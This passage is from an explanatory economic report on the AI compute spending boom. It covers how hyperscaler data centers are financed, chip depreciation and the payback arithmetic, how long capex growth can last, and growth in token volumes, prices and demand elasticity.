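# Whether AI Demand Can Sustain the Compute Spending Boom, and What a Bust Would Do to the Economy

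## What is being built, who pays for it, and what would count as a bubble

Since 2023 technology companies have been building data centers, large halls full of computers, to develop artificial intelligence (AI) models and run them for customers. Four of the biggest companies plan to spend more than $740 billion on these sites this year, according to Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026). They expect to earn the money back by selling what the models produce. Sellers usually charge by the token, a word or part of a word that models read or write as a single unit.

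Economists and investors disagree on whether customers will buy enough tokens, at high enough prices, to cover what the builders spend. The answer matters well outside the technology industry. *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026) points out that pension funds, insurers and banks hold much of the builders' debt. *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) credits the boom with helping to keep world growth "surprisingly resilient" through trade disputes and higher energy prices.

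### Buildings that last and chips that don't

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) calculates the cost of a large modern campus that draws 200 megawatts, about as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes. The buildings cost $2.2 billion, the substations and grid connections about $0.4 billion, and the computing equipment $5.6 billion, most of it for servers built around AI chips. Computing equipment is therefore roughly two-thirds of the $8.2 billion total, whereas in earlier data centers the building took a larger share. Many of those earlier data centers are poorly suited to AI because a rack of AI chips draws 80 to 120 kilowatts or more and increasingly needs liquid cooling, while a rack of ordinary servers draws 5 to 10 kilowatts and can be cooled with air.

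The chips are used for training and inference. Training creates a model by processing enormous quantities of text and other data, adjusting the model's internal numbers until its predictions are good. Inference is running the finished model each time someone asks it a question or sets it a task. Training can happen wherever power is cheap and plentiful, while inference often has to happen near users, who want quick answers. The more important difference for the finances is who pays. Customers pay for inference, but developers pay for training in advance, hoping that customers will like the model. A data center kept busy by training is therefore weak evidence of paying customers.

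The building, the substation and the power lines can serve for decades, but the chips lose their value within a few years, though estimates of how many differ. *When 15-Year Debt Meets 5-Year Silicon*, from the trade newsletter ARPU, uses the usual rule of thumb of five years. The economist Storm, who expects the boom to fail, predicts that the chips may be economically obsolete in two or three. An obsolete chip still works, but once newer chips produce tokens more cheaply, its owner has to cut prices.

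How much this matters is easy to see from a simple payback condition that Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, set out for the owners of AI infrastructure:

$$\text{AI revenue} \;\geq\; \frac{\text{CapEx}}{L} + \text{Opex} + rK$$

CapEx is capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets, and *L* is the number of years those assets stay useful. Opex covers running costs such as power, cooling and staff. *K* is the capital invested, and *r* is the yearly return that its providers require. If the buildings and power equipment at the 200-megawatt campus last twenty years, they lose $0.13 billion in value a year. The chips lose $1.12 billion a year if they last five years and $1.87 billion if they last three. Shortening the chips' life from five years to three therefore adds $0.75 billion to the annual cost, more than five times the yearly loss in value of the buildings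 and power equipment.

### One dollar, from lender to user

Savers who invest in bond funds are helping to pay for Hyperion, a data center in Louisiana that Meta, the owner of Facebook, will use. In 2025, funds run by Pimco, one of the world's largest bond investors, put about $18 billion into the project's debt (Schmedders, 2026, *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*). The borrower is Beignet, a separate company set up for the project. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own 80 percent of Beignet, and Meta owns 20 percent. Beignet borrowed $27 billion and pays the builders. Meta will pay rent from 2029, when the site should open, and the rent will repay the bonds.

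Michigan Public (2025) compared the arrangement to a mortgage, except that the loan never appears on Meta's balance sheet. Similar arrangements are now used by many of the hyperscalers, the companies that own the largest cloud and data center businesses (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and, in most counts, Oracle). BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) calls this "shadow borrowing."

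The saver's money probably goes into buildings and power supply. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, these would cost about $26 billion for Hyperion's 2 gigawatts, leaving little for chips in a project worth $30 billion. He notes that hyperscalers pay for much of their computing equipment themselves, while outside lenders mostly finance the buildings and power. The hyperscalers' money belongs to their shareholders, who could otherwise have received it as dividends. So in these deals, shareholders tend to pay for the computing equipment, which ages fast and comes largely from the chipmaker Nvidia, while lenders pay for the slower-aging buildings and power supply.

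Neoclouds are smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips, often bought with borrowed money. CoreWeave, one of the best known, raised $7.5 billion from a group that included funds run by Blackstone, Magnetar and Carlyle, and CDPQ, a Canadian pension manager. Much of the lending to neoclouds is private credit, meaning loans that investment funds and insurers make outside the banks and the public bond market. Microsoft supplied about two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, so the pension money CDPQ manages depends slightly on how much computing Microsoft wants to rent. Nvidia has promised that until 2032 it will buy computing capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell.

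The next group is the AI labs, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that develop the leading models. They rent computing power, train models on it and sell the tokens. Neither company had a public credit rating in March 2026, when Van Nieuwerburgh judged that neither could have supported financing on this scale alone. By renting from hyperscalers, they benefited indirectly from the hyperscalers' good credit.

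The chain ends with customers such as a software firm that pays by the token or a student with a monthly subscription. Their payments have to flow back through the lab and the cloud company to the lender. The one large exception is a hyperscaler that can pay its rent from another profitable business. Meta could pay the rent on Hyperion from advertising revenue without ever selling a token. That reassures bondholders, but it means that rent paid on time does not prove demand for AI.

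Some of the money also comes from circular financing, in which chipmakers invest in AI labs that spend the money on chips, and cloud companies fund startups that then rent their servers, as interest.co.nz describes. Suppliers in many industries help their customers buy, and this is fine if those customers later find customers of their own. Until then, the supplier's sales figures overstate what outsiders will pay for. Chipmakers also often guarantee a minimum resale value for chips that borrowers pledge as collateral, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai that summarizes a Federal Reserve report. In a downturn, a chipmaker could therefore lose far more than the debts on its own books suggest.

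### Overpriced shares, excess capacity and bad debt

People who ask whether AI is a bubble may be asking about share prices, the number of data centers, or loans, and the answer can be different for each.

Economists mostly use "bubble" to describe prices. Wang and Chen write the price of an asset as *P* = *F* + *B*. *F* is the value today of all the cash the asset will bring its owner, and *B*, the bubble, is whatever buyers pay on top because they expect to resell at a higher price. Nobody can observe *F*. For an AI company, it depends on profits in the 2030s, and a small change in the assumed profit margin or chip life changes the estimate a great deal. A high price may therefore mean that buyers are irrational or that the analyst's estimate of *F* is too low.

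Excess capacity means more computing power than customers will pay for at a price that covers its cost. Revenue is then less than the right-hand side of the payback condition. This can happen even when data centers run day and night, because they still lose money if tokens sell too cheaply.

A borrower defaults when its cash does not cover interest and repayments as they fall due, so timing and safety margins matter more than long-run value. Schmedders cites an estimate by Van Nieuwerburgh that Hyperion will have $1.12 of cash for every dollar it owes. One of CoreWeave's loans runs about 24 months longer than the average customer contract backing it. When those contracts end, CoreWeave will have to renew them or find new customers for chips that are by then several years old.

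Overpriced shares, overbuilding and bad debt can each occur without the others. A chipmaker with full order books, high profits and little debt can be overpriced if its shareholders assume that today's chip shortage will last forever. When the shortage eases, its shares fall, but every data center is still busy and every lender still gets paid. A hyperscaler might overbuild because it fears losing customers to a rival. Its new data centers earn poor returns for years, but it services its debts from its older businesses, and if investors expected the poor returns, its shares were never overpriced. In a case Van Nieuwerburgh describes, chips or grid connections arrive late, so a project opens with less capacity than its lenders counted on and cannot pay them. That debt would go bad because the industry had built too little, while scarcity was making every finished data center more valuable.

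These troubles can also set one another off. Schmedders argues that this could happen without any large customer defaulting. If a few technology giants merely cut their plans, investors could mark down shares, bonds and private loans together, and lenders might then refuse to finance new projects or refinance old ones. His one piece of evidence for these links is that the rating agency S&P gave a negative outlook to Meta and also to the companies that had borrowed to build two Meta data centers, in Louisiana and Texas. A negative outlook is only a warning, though, and no bondholder has lost a payment because of it.

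AI spending could be a bubble even if AI is useful. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, recalls the telecom boom of the late 1990s, when companies laid far more cable than anyone then needed. Many of them went bankrupt, but demand later caught up and the networks were used. The comparison is less reassuring for AI than it looks, because chips, unlike cable, can't sit idle for ten years and still be useful. On Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, only about a third of the money in a new campus goes to buildings and power, which could still be useful after that long.

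Wang and Chen point out that productivity gains may go to AI companies' customers rather than their shareholders, for instance if competition forces prices down. A study showing that AI makes office workers faster therefore does not show that AI shares are worth their price. A fall in share prices would not mean that the technology had stopped working.

### Two questions, and the boom so far

This report asks whether demand for tokens, and the spending that depends on it, can keep growing, and what would happen to the wider economy if they stopped. Wachter and Wachter argue in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their spending. Chicago Booth says the hyperscalers are not in financial difficulty now. Both can be right, because the bankruptcy risk depends on future profits.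 Aldasoro and colleagues describe the danger to the economy as a sequence in which falling asset prices tighten credit, investment drops, and demand weakens across the economy.

The boom took off in 2023, soon after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the Federal Reserve's count of $130 billion in debt issued by companies for advanced computing that year. Aldasoro and colleagues calculate that AI firms grew from 24 percent of the American stock market's value in 2022 to 40 percent in 2025. In 2025 the hyperscalers' capital expenditure reached about $380 billion, Beignet sold its record bond issue, and by November local public radio was explaining what would happen if the bubble burst. In 2026 spending was on course to double. Debt issuance passed $680 billion by October, on top of more than $3 trillion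 in leases, guarantees and purchase contracts that do not count as debt. Lenders had meanwhile become choosier. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, shows that worldwide AI borrowing fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, although Moltzen counts $50 billion raised by four companies in the week to November 5. On November 19 Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its first sale of shares to the public. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 10 percent that week, but AI shares rallied at the end of the month.

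Token counts, company accounts, buyer surveys, spending forecasts and calculations from growth rates help show whether the boom can continue. National accounts, earlier booms and economic models help show what a bust would do. Debt records help with both questions because they show how far spending has exceeded income and who would take the losses. Share prices also help with both, because they reflect what investors expect of AI demand and a fall in them would make households poorer.

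## How long spending can compound: the arithmetic

### Three growth rates

Vanguard, an American fund manager, puts the hyperscalers' capital expenditure (capex) at $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026, a rise of 87 percent. Four more years of growth at that rate would take it to about $9.5 trillion in 2030. American gross domestic product (GDP) is now about $32.5 trillion. If it grows 5 percent a year before adjusting for inflation, it will reach $39.5 trillion in 2030. A handful of companies would then be spending the equivalent of 24 percent of GDP, mostly on data centers.

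The GDP figure is the average for the first three quarters of 2026, from official statistics republished in Equibles' *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*. Third-quarter GDP was 5.9 percent higher than a year earlier, but assuming 6 percent growth instead of 5 lowers the 2030 share only to 23 percent.

The capex figure is less certain. Vanguard labels the $777 billion "actual," although the year was not over. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counts more than $515 billion spent by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the first nine months, and the four companies' own plans add up to $720–740 billion for the full year. Other figures are higher. *The macro implications of the AI investment boom* (Slok, van Steenis and colleagues, 2026) gives a consensus of analysts' forecasts of $892 billion for those four plus Oracle, and Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* gives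 $957 billion for nine companies, four of them Chinese. Part of the gap arises because some companies include certain leases in capex and others don't, as Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* explains.

The starting level of capex hardly matters when growth is fast. If capex grows 87 percent a year, starting from $1 trillion instead of $777 billion means it reaches any given share of GDP about five months sooner, compared with nearly three years sooner if it grows 15 percent a year.

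The table repeats the calculation for annual growth of 40 and 15 percent. The first rate is close to the average since 2020, about 41 percent a year on Vanguard's capex series, and the second is within the 11 to 19 percent a year that current forecasts imply for the rest of the decade. The first yardstick is American home building at the peak of the housing boom in 2005, when it came to 6.6 percent of GDP, according to Slok's *AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing Boom* (2026). The second is everything American businesses spend on offices, factories, machinery and software, which is $4.3 trillion a year, or about 14 percent of GDP, according to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026).

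| Capex growth per year | Capex in 2030 | Equivalent share of GDP in 2030 | Passes the housing peak | Roughly equals all business investment today, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | $9.5 trillion | 24% | 2028 | 2029 |
| 40% | $3.0 trillion | 7.6% | 2030 | 2032 |
| 15% | $1.4 trillion | 3.4% | 2038 | 2045 |

Spending growth of 87 percent a year becomes hard to believe in 2028 and close to impossible in 2029. Growth of 40 percent could last until about 2030, and growth of 15 percent is arithmetically possible for more than a decade. These shares of GDP are only a rough guide, because hyperscalers build all over the world and import much of their equipment. Axios also warns against mapping any one company's spending onto GDP.

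The hyperscalers would probably run short of money before their spending outgrew what the economy could support. Apollo's *Hyperscaler Credit Rests on One Consensus Assumption* reports that analysts expect their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before capex, to rise from $600 billion to $2 trillion. Capex would exceed $2 trillion in 2028 if it grew 87 percent a year, in 2029 at 40 percent, and in 2033 at 15 percent. From then on, the hyperscalers would have to borrow or sell new shares every year to cover part of their capex.

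If AI makes the whole economy grow faster, the ceiling on capex rises, but this helps far more if capex grows moderately than if it keeps up its recent pace. Investment Officer, a trade publication for fund managers, summarizes an outlook in which AI lifts American growth toward 3 percent a year after inflation, from a forecast 2.25 percent in 2026. Adding that three-quarters of a point to GDP growth lowers the 24 percent share in 2030 to 23 percent. If GDP instead grew 10 percent a year in money terms, double the rate assumed above, capex growing at 87 percent would match today's share of business investment only about three months later than in the table. The delay would be a little over a year with capex growing at 40 percent, and twenty years at 15 percent.

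This arithmetic doesn't show when growth will slow, or whether spending will then rise more gently, level off or collapse. Epoch AI calculated that five hyperscalers had raised capex by 70 percent a year since the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, and that the same trend would bring them to $770 billion in 2026. Companies and analysts expected less at the time. The trend was more accurate than their forecasts, though still too low by the consensus that Slok and colleagues report. In the third quarter of 2026, the four companies that Fitzgerald tracks spent 84 percent more than a year earlier and 22 percent more than in the previous quarter. Growth of 70 percent a year can't go on forever, but someone who sold chip shares in 2024 for that reason would have sold too early.

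### Why a plateau would slow the economy

Even the mild endings have a cost, because economic growth depends on how much capex changes from one year to the next. If *I* is capex and *Y* is GDP, the most that capex can add directly to growth in year *t* is

$$\frac{I_t - I_{t-1}}{Y_{t-1}}$$

In 2026 capex rose by $361 billion, or 1.2 percent of the previous year's GDP. On Vanguard's consensus path, capex then alternates through 2030 between about $1.1 trillion in odd years and $1.2 trillion in even ones. The $323 billion increase in 2027 adds 1.0 percentage point to growth. Spending sets another record in 2028, but it rises by only $100 billion and adds 0.3 points. In 2029 spending falls back to its 2027 level of $1.1 trillion, which takes 0.3 points off growth.

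These are upper limits, since much of the money goes abroad to pay for imported chips. *算力狂欢的“倒计时”* (2026), an article on China National Radio's website, reports an estimate by Vicky Redwood of the research firm Capital Economics that AI investment will fall by about 10 percent in 2028 and take 0.1 percentage points off American growth. If investment is then around $1.1 trillion, a 10 percent fall equals 0.3 percent of GDP, so her estimate implies that American output would fall by about a third of the lost investment. She expects Asian economies that depend on chip exports to suffer more.

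Losing 0.1 points of growth, or even a full point, would not by itself cause a recession in America now. The latest official estimate is that the economy grew at an annualized rate of 4.3% after inflation in the third quarter (Brown, 2026). But part of the optimism about next year depends on the boost from AI investment continuing. In July Vanguard (2026) predicted that the American economy would grow faster in 2027 than most forecasters expected, mainly because AI investment was accelerating. That source of growth would disappear if investment leveled off, while growth from workers producing more with AI would continue. Only this second kind of growth supports the optimist's reply about a rising ceiling.

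Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, makes the same point with shares of GDP. On his figures, hyperscaler capex rises from 1.4 percent of GDP in 2025 to 3.1 percent in 2027, a gain of about 0.85 points a year. Home building gained 0.5 points a year in its fastest phase, from 2002 to 2005. He warns that a boom that builds this quickly "can unwind at a similar pace," but the fall need not mirror the rise. Data centers take years to build, and much of the money companies raise in 2027 will pay for projects in 2028, according to the China National Radio article. Contracts and half-finished buildings would slow the fall at first. The fall could later become steeper than the rise, because companies can drop planned orders much faster than suppliers can expand a chip factory.

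Analysts disagree about whether spending will plateau. Apollo's *Peak Growth in AI Capex May Be Behind Us* gives a higher consensus path, from about $1 trillion in 2026 to roughly $2 trillion in 2030. That average increase of $250 billion a year would keep adding around 0.7 points to growth before subtracting imports. The China National Radio article reports that JPMorgan's analysts expect AI capex to almost double to $1.4 trillion in 2027 and then barely grow from quarter to quarter by early 2028. *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth* reports that UBS expects spending to grow 25 percent in 2027 and 6 percent in 2028. The starting point matters more for the boost to growth than it did for compounding. If the five hyperscalers spend $892 billion this year, as Slok and colleagues report, and $1,131 billion next year, the boost in 2027 is 0.7 points,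 already well below this year's.

Token sales could make up for part of the lost boost, because data centers keep producing tokens after construction ends, and GDP includes tokens sold to households, governments and foreign customers. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), a study by economists at the Bank of Italy, estimates that a fully used data center could soon add as much to GDP each year through its sales as its construction did. As long as companies add more chips than they retire, total output can keep rising while capex is flat. The study's estimate depends on rental prices staying high, though, and it leaves out customers who use AI as an input to something else, because GDP counts only the final product.

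### When demand merely grows more slowly

Capex can fall while demand for tokens is still rising. Economists call this the accelerator effect, and it follows from two simple assumptions. The first is that the stock of capital, *K*, loses a fraction *δ* each year to wear and obsolescence and gains whatever companies invest:

$$K_t = (1-\delta)K_{t-1} + I_t$$

The second is that companies keep the capital stock in proportion to demand. If demand grows at rate *g*, the capital stock has to grow at *g* too, and the investment this requires is

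$$I_t = (g_t + \delta)K_{t-1}$$

Companies therefore invest to replace old equipment (*δ*) and to serve new demand (*g*). Suppose an industry starts with $1,000 billion of capital and loses a fifth of it each year. Demand grows by 60 percent in the first year, 30 percent in the second and 10 percent a year after that.

| Year | Growth in demand | Replacement ($ billion) | Expansion ($ billion) | Total capex ($ billion) |
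|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 200 | 600 | 800 |
| 2 | 30% | 320 | 480 | 800 |
| 3 | 10% | 416 | 208 | 624 |
| 4 | 10% | 458 | 229 | 686 |

In the second year, demand grows by 30 percent and capex doesn't grow at all. In the third, demand sets another record, but capex falls by 22 percent. The industry's orders with chipmakers and builders fall with it, even though no customer has left and no one has made a mistake.

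Replacement spending limits the fall in capex, especially for equipment that wears out quickly. Capex in the third year falls by 11 percent if capital loses a third of its value each year, but by 44 percent if it loses a twentieth, as buildings might. A slowdown in demand should therefore hurt construction firms and makers of power equipment more than chipmakers. Carpinelli and colleagues similarly argue that a permanent rise in demand for computing creates a lasting need for replacement spending. But owners will replace old chips only if they think it is worth the money, and in a glut they can leave the racks empty.

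Real companies don't follow the equation closely. Newer chips produce more tokens per dollar, so replacement also adds capacity. If a company replaces a fifth of its chips with new ones that do twice as much for the same price, its capacity grows 20 percent without any spending on expansion. That makes capex more vulnerable to a slowdown in demand than the table suggests. A shortage has the opposite effect, because if customers are already waiting for computing power, companies can keep building at full speed for some time after demand growth slows. Capex can also dip for reasons unrelated to demand. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

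### What a trillion dollars has to earn

Lenders and engineers often combine two parts of the payback condition, the yearly loss in value and the return on capital, into one level payment, as in a fixed-rate mortgage. For an asset that costs *K*, lasts *L* years and has to return *r* a year, the annual charge is

$$\frac{K\,r}{1-(1+r)^{-L}}$$

To earn a 12 percent return, $1 trillion of equipment has to bring in $277 billion a year after power, staff and other running costs if it lasts five years, or $416 billion a year if it lasts three. The sales required are that amount divided by the cash margin, the share of revenue left after running costs. The margins below are assumptions.

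| Asset life | Annual charge ($ billion) | Revenue needed at a 50% margin ($ billion) | Revenue needed at a 70% margin ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 592 | 1,183 | 845 |
| 3 years | 416 | 833 | 595 |
| 5 years | 277 | 555 | 396 |
| 7 years | 219 | 438 | 313 |

Shortening the chips' life from five years to three raises the annual charge by half, while extending it from five to seven lowers the charge by only about a fifth. The required return matters much less for assets this short-lived. Cutting it from 12 percent to 8 reduces the annual charge for chips that last five years from $277 billion to $250 billion. Cheap loans therefore do little to offset the cost of early obsolescence, which is why accountants and investors argue so much about how long chips last.

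Only part of an actual $1 trillion in spending would go to chips. Computing equipment makes up about 68 percent of the cost of a campus at Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, and Carpinelli and colleagues arrive at almost the same share for a single rack of Nvidia chips. If the rest of the campus lasts twenty years, the annual charge on $1 trillion falls to $232 billion with chips that last five years and $327 billion with chips that last three.

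The same method gives a rough test of the consensus forecasts. On Vanguard's path, hyperscalers spend $5.4 trillion from 2026 through 2030. With five-year chips, the annual charge on all of that in 2030 is about $1.25 trillion. Analysts expect operating cash flow to rise by $1.4 trillion, which would cover the charge and leave about $150 billion if the whole increase arrives by 2030. At a 50 percent margin, covering the charge would take $2.5 trillion of extra revenue, about 6 percent of GDP that year, though customers outside the United States would pay some of it. These figures overstate what AI needs to earn, since hyperscalers also build ordinary data centers and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. Published estimates of the revenue AI needs to break even differ largely because they use different lifetimes, margins and returns.

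With three-year chips, the charge in 2030 would be about the same, at $1.22 trillion, because the companies would already have retired the chips they bought in 2026 and 2027. But they would have to cover it with revenue from three years' worth of chips instead of five. They would have less capacity to sell for the same yearly budget, so each remaining chip would have to earn 50% more.

At recent rental prices, data centers seem able to earn back their costs easily. Carpinelli and colleagues put the full cost of a rack of 72 Nvidia chips at $4.5 million, including its share of the building and cooling, and the running costs at $190,000 a year. In October 2025, the cheapest of three cloud companies they checked charged $6.6 million a year for one rack. They conclude that a data center can pay for itself in about a year. By the formula above, the rack's owner needs about $1.2 million a year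 to earn 12 percent if the chips last five years, and $1.6 million if they last three. Even if the chips last only three years, the rental price could fall by three-quarters and the owner would still earn about 12 percent.

There are good reasons to doubt that owners earn such a margin. Carpinelli and colleagues point out that their estimate leaves out cloud software, company overheads, the hours when chips are idle or broken, and the discounts large customers get for signing long contracts. A list price during a shortage is also a poor guide to the price in the third or fifth year, when the owner still needs the income. And many of the biggest tenants are AI labs, which can pay rent with their investors' money. They can keep paying for the life of the chips only if they sell enough tokens to cover the rent or keep finding someone to fund the difference.

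## Counts of tokens and their prices

The labs' sales depend on how many tokens customers buy and at what price. The best counts show token volume growing much faster than spending on data centers. Prices are harder to track than volume because customers keep moving to better models and many tokens have no price.

### How many tokens

Google publishes the longest series. Its systems processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024, roughly 480 trillion a year later and more than 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, according to Google's *I/O 2026* (2026). That total includes its free products as well as what it sells. A narrower series counts only the tokens that Google's own models process through its API (application programming interface), which customers' software uses to send them requests. The table shows both series. Its totals for July and October 2025 come from Google (2025), and most of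 its API figures come from a compilation in Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026).

| Announced | All Google products (trillion tokens a month) | API only (billion tokens a minute) |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 9.7 | – |
| May 2025 | 480 | – |
| July 2025 | 980 | – |
| October 2025 | 1,300 | 7 |
| February 2026 | – | 10 |
| April 2026 | – | 16 |
| May 2026 | 3,200 | 19 |
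| July 2026 | – | 22 |
| October 2026 | – | 32 |

The overall total rose 49-fold in the first year and about sevenfold in the second. Monthly growth slowed during the second year, from 22 percent between May and October 2025 to 14 percent between October 2025 and May 2026. API traffic rose 4.6-fold in the year to October 2026, or roughly 40 to 60 percent each quarter. That is also slower than in 2025, when it rose 52-fold by the investor Tunguz's calculation. It is still far faster than the growth in capital expenditure at the four largest builders, which was 84 percent over the past year.

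Google's API processed 19 billion tokens a minute in May 2026, or about 820 trillion a month, a quarter of the company's total. The share was about the same in October 2025, so API customers' use has grown about as fast as the rest. The total has therefore not grown merely because Google added AI to free products. But the other three-quarters of the tokens come mostly from services whose users don't pay by the token.

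Other companies' figures are less complete. Tunguz reports that Microsoft expected more than 250 customers to process over a trillion tokens each in a year. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Google had more than 375 customers above that level in May 2026 and nearly 500 by July. Heavy use therefore extends well beyond a few buyers, but these figures can't be added up to a market total.

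OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can use many competing labs' models through one account. *State of AI* (2026) analyzes 100 trillion tokens of its traffic, about as many as Google's systems processed in a single day in May 2026. The data show which models developers choose and at what price. They probably overstate how readily customers in general switch, because OpenRouter's users have chosen a service that makes switching easy, while many large companies buy directly from a lab or cloud provider.

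### More users, and many more tokens per user

Part of the growth in tokens comes from new users. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* reports that ChatGPT's weekly users rose from under 400 million in January 2025 to nearly 800 million in August, and that growth may have slowed afterward. Google's Gemini chatbot went from 650 million monthly users to more than a billion in the year to October 2026, but grew only about 5 percent in the last three months. Even if the number of people using Google's products had grown at Gemini's rate of 54 percent a year, tokens per user would have had to more than quadruple to explain the sevenfold increase in Google's total tokens.

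Models now use more tokens for each answer because many of them first write out a long chain of intermediate steps. Their answers tend to improve when they work for longer. *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that as tokens get cheaper, buyers want deeper reasoning, which uses more tokens to check and refine each answer.

Agents add even more tokens. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a web browser. Before each step, it typically processes the whole record of its earlier steps again. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the record is 100,000 tokens long after fifty steps, but the model has processed 2.55 million tokens in total. A task with twice as many steps requires the model to process about four times as many tokens.

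*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that coding agents' token use per request rose from 41,000 in March 2026 to 118,000 in October. People are also giving agents longer tasks. By May 2026, 70 percent of the users studied in OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* had asked its agent Codex for something that would take a person more than an hour. Among OpenAI's own staff, the heaviest 1 percent of users regularly got more than 60 hours of agent work in a day by running many agents at once. The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* cautions that the figures on Codex's success come from OpenAI, which sells it.

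The labs are among the heaviest users of tokens. The median OpenAI researcher used $14 worth a day in late March 2026, according to Tunguz, and more than $600 worth by mid-August, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). By October the figure was $2,400, according to OpenAI's November follow-up with the same main title. Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month, according to Emberson's piece of that title.

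These amounts are at list prices, which OpenAI doesn't pay for its own models. Its internal use brings in no revenue and uses chips that could serve customers. Like training, it keeps data centers busy in expectation of later sales. It may also be an early sign of what customers will want. But $2,400 a day is $600,000 over 250 working days, more than most employers pay an engineer. Few employers could justify that without an enormous gain in output.

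### Old capabilities get cheaper, the newest models often don't

To measure price at fixed quality, researchers choose a score on a standard test and track the price of the cheapest model that reaches it. Epoch AI used this method and found that prices fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, or at least 70 percent a year. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) cites Appenzeller's estimate of a faster decline, tenfold every year.

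Prices have fallen much less for customers who always want the best model. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) assembled historical prices from Epoch AI and the testing firm Artificial Analysis in *The Price of Progress*, and point out that much of the progress on difficult tests has required more expensive models. In May 2026 Anthropic charged $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written for Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Digital Applied (2026). It had charged the same for Claude 3 Sonnet in March 2024. The more capable Opus 4.7 cost $5 and $25 in May 2026.

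The price of a task can rise even when the price per token is steady. If a coding agent goes from using 41,000 tokens per request to using 118,000, the price per token has to fall by 65 percent to keep the cost of a request the same.

The average price customers actually pay can stay fairly steady if they keep upgrading to the newest models, even as the price of models of last year's quality falls sharply. If customers decide last year's quality is good enough, the average price could drop by 70 to 90 percent a year. The labs' revenue therefore depends heavily on whether each new model does something customers will pay extra for.

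### Revenue is volume times price

If *V* is the number of tokens sold and *P* the average price, revenue is

$$R = P \times V$$

If the price per token falls 80 percent, volume has to rise fivefold to hold revenue level and tenfold to double it. Google's API volume rose 4.6-fold in a year. If its average price fell 70 percent, revenue would have grown nearly 40 percent, and if it fell 90 percent, revenue would have shrunk by more than half. The volume figures alone don't show which of these happened.

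At 32 billion tokens a minute, Google's API handles about 17 quadrillion tokens a year, so each dollar in the average price per million tokens adds about $17 billion to annual revenue. Rijo gives a price of $2 per million for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released in October 2026. If that were the average price, the API would bring in about $34 billion a year. By the previous section's formula, $1 trillion of equipment that lasts five years needs $555 billion in annual revenue at a 50 percent margin. Earning that much at $2 per million would take more than 16 times Google's current API traffic, or more than 80 times if the price fell another 80 percent.

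Whether falling prices raise or lower revenue depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which volume rises when the price falls 1 percent. If the elasticity *ε* is constant and *A* stands for everything else that affects demand, then

$$V = A\,P^{-\varepsilon} \qquad \text{and} \qquad R = A\,P^{\,1-\varepsilon}$$

When the price falls, revenue rises only if *ε* is greater than 1. Economists call demand elastic if *ε* is above 1 and inelastic if it is below 1.

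| Elasticity | Volume after an 80% price cut | Revenue after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 times as high | Down 55% |
| 1 | 5 times as high | Unchanged |
| 1.43 | 10 times as high | Doubled |
| 2 | 25 times as high | 5 times as high |

### The case for elastic demand

Optimists often cite the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that England's coal consumption had soared after James Watt introduced a more efficient steam engine, because the engine made steam power cheap enough for industries that had never used it. In the AI version of this argument, computing power corresponds to coal, and tokens correspond to the work that steam engines did. If engineers double the number of tokens a chip can produce, the industry needs more chips only if customers then want more than twice as many tokens. When prices fall in line with costs, revenue rises under the same condition,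 which is an elasticity of demand above 1.

*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes how demand could be that elastic. A task that takes a million tokens and is worth $2 to a company would lose money at $5 per million tokens but is profitable at $1. Each price cut makes more such tasks profitable. How many more depends on how much work is worth slightly less than the tokens it needs. There could be a great deal of it, since companies leave many documents unread and much software untested because paying people to do the work costs too much.

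*Photons = Tokens* uses the Chinese lab DeepSeek as an example. In January 2025 it released a leading model that cost about a tenth of the going rate to run. Investors at first sold AI shares, fearing that the industry would need fewer chips, but demand surged as cheaper tokens made uses such as bulk document processing and continuous code generation practical. Some of the surge would have happened at the old price, because models were also improving and new users were arriving, so the episode is weaker evidence that lower prices raise demand than it first appears.

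A formula in *The Headless Firm* suggests why cheaper tokens might sometimes matter little. The cost of letting an agent act is the computing cost plus the expected cost of its mistakes:

$$MC = C_{\text{compute}} + \mathbb{E}[r \cdot p]$$

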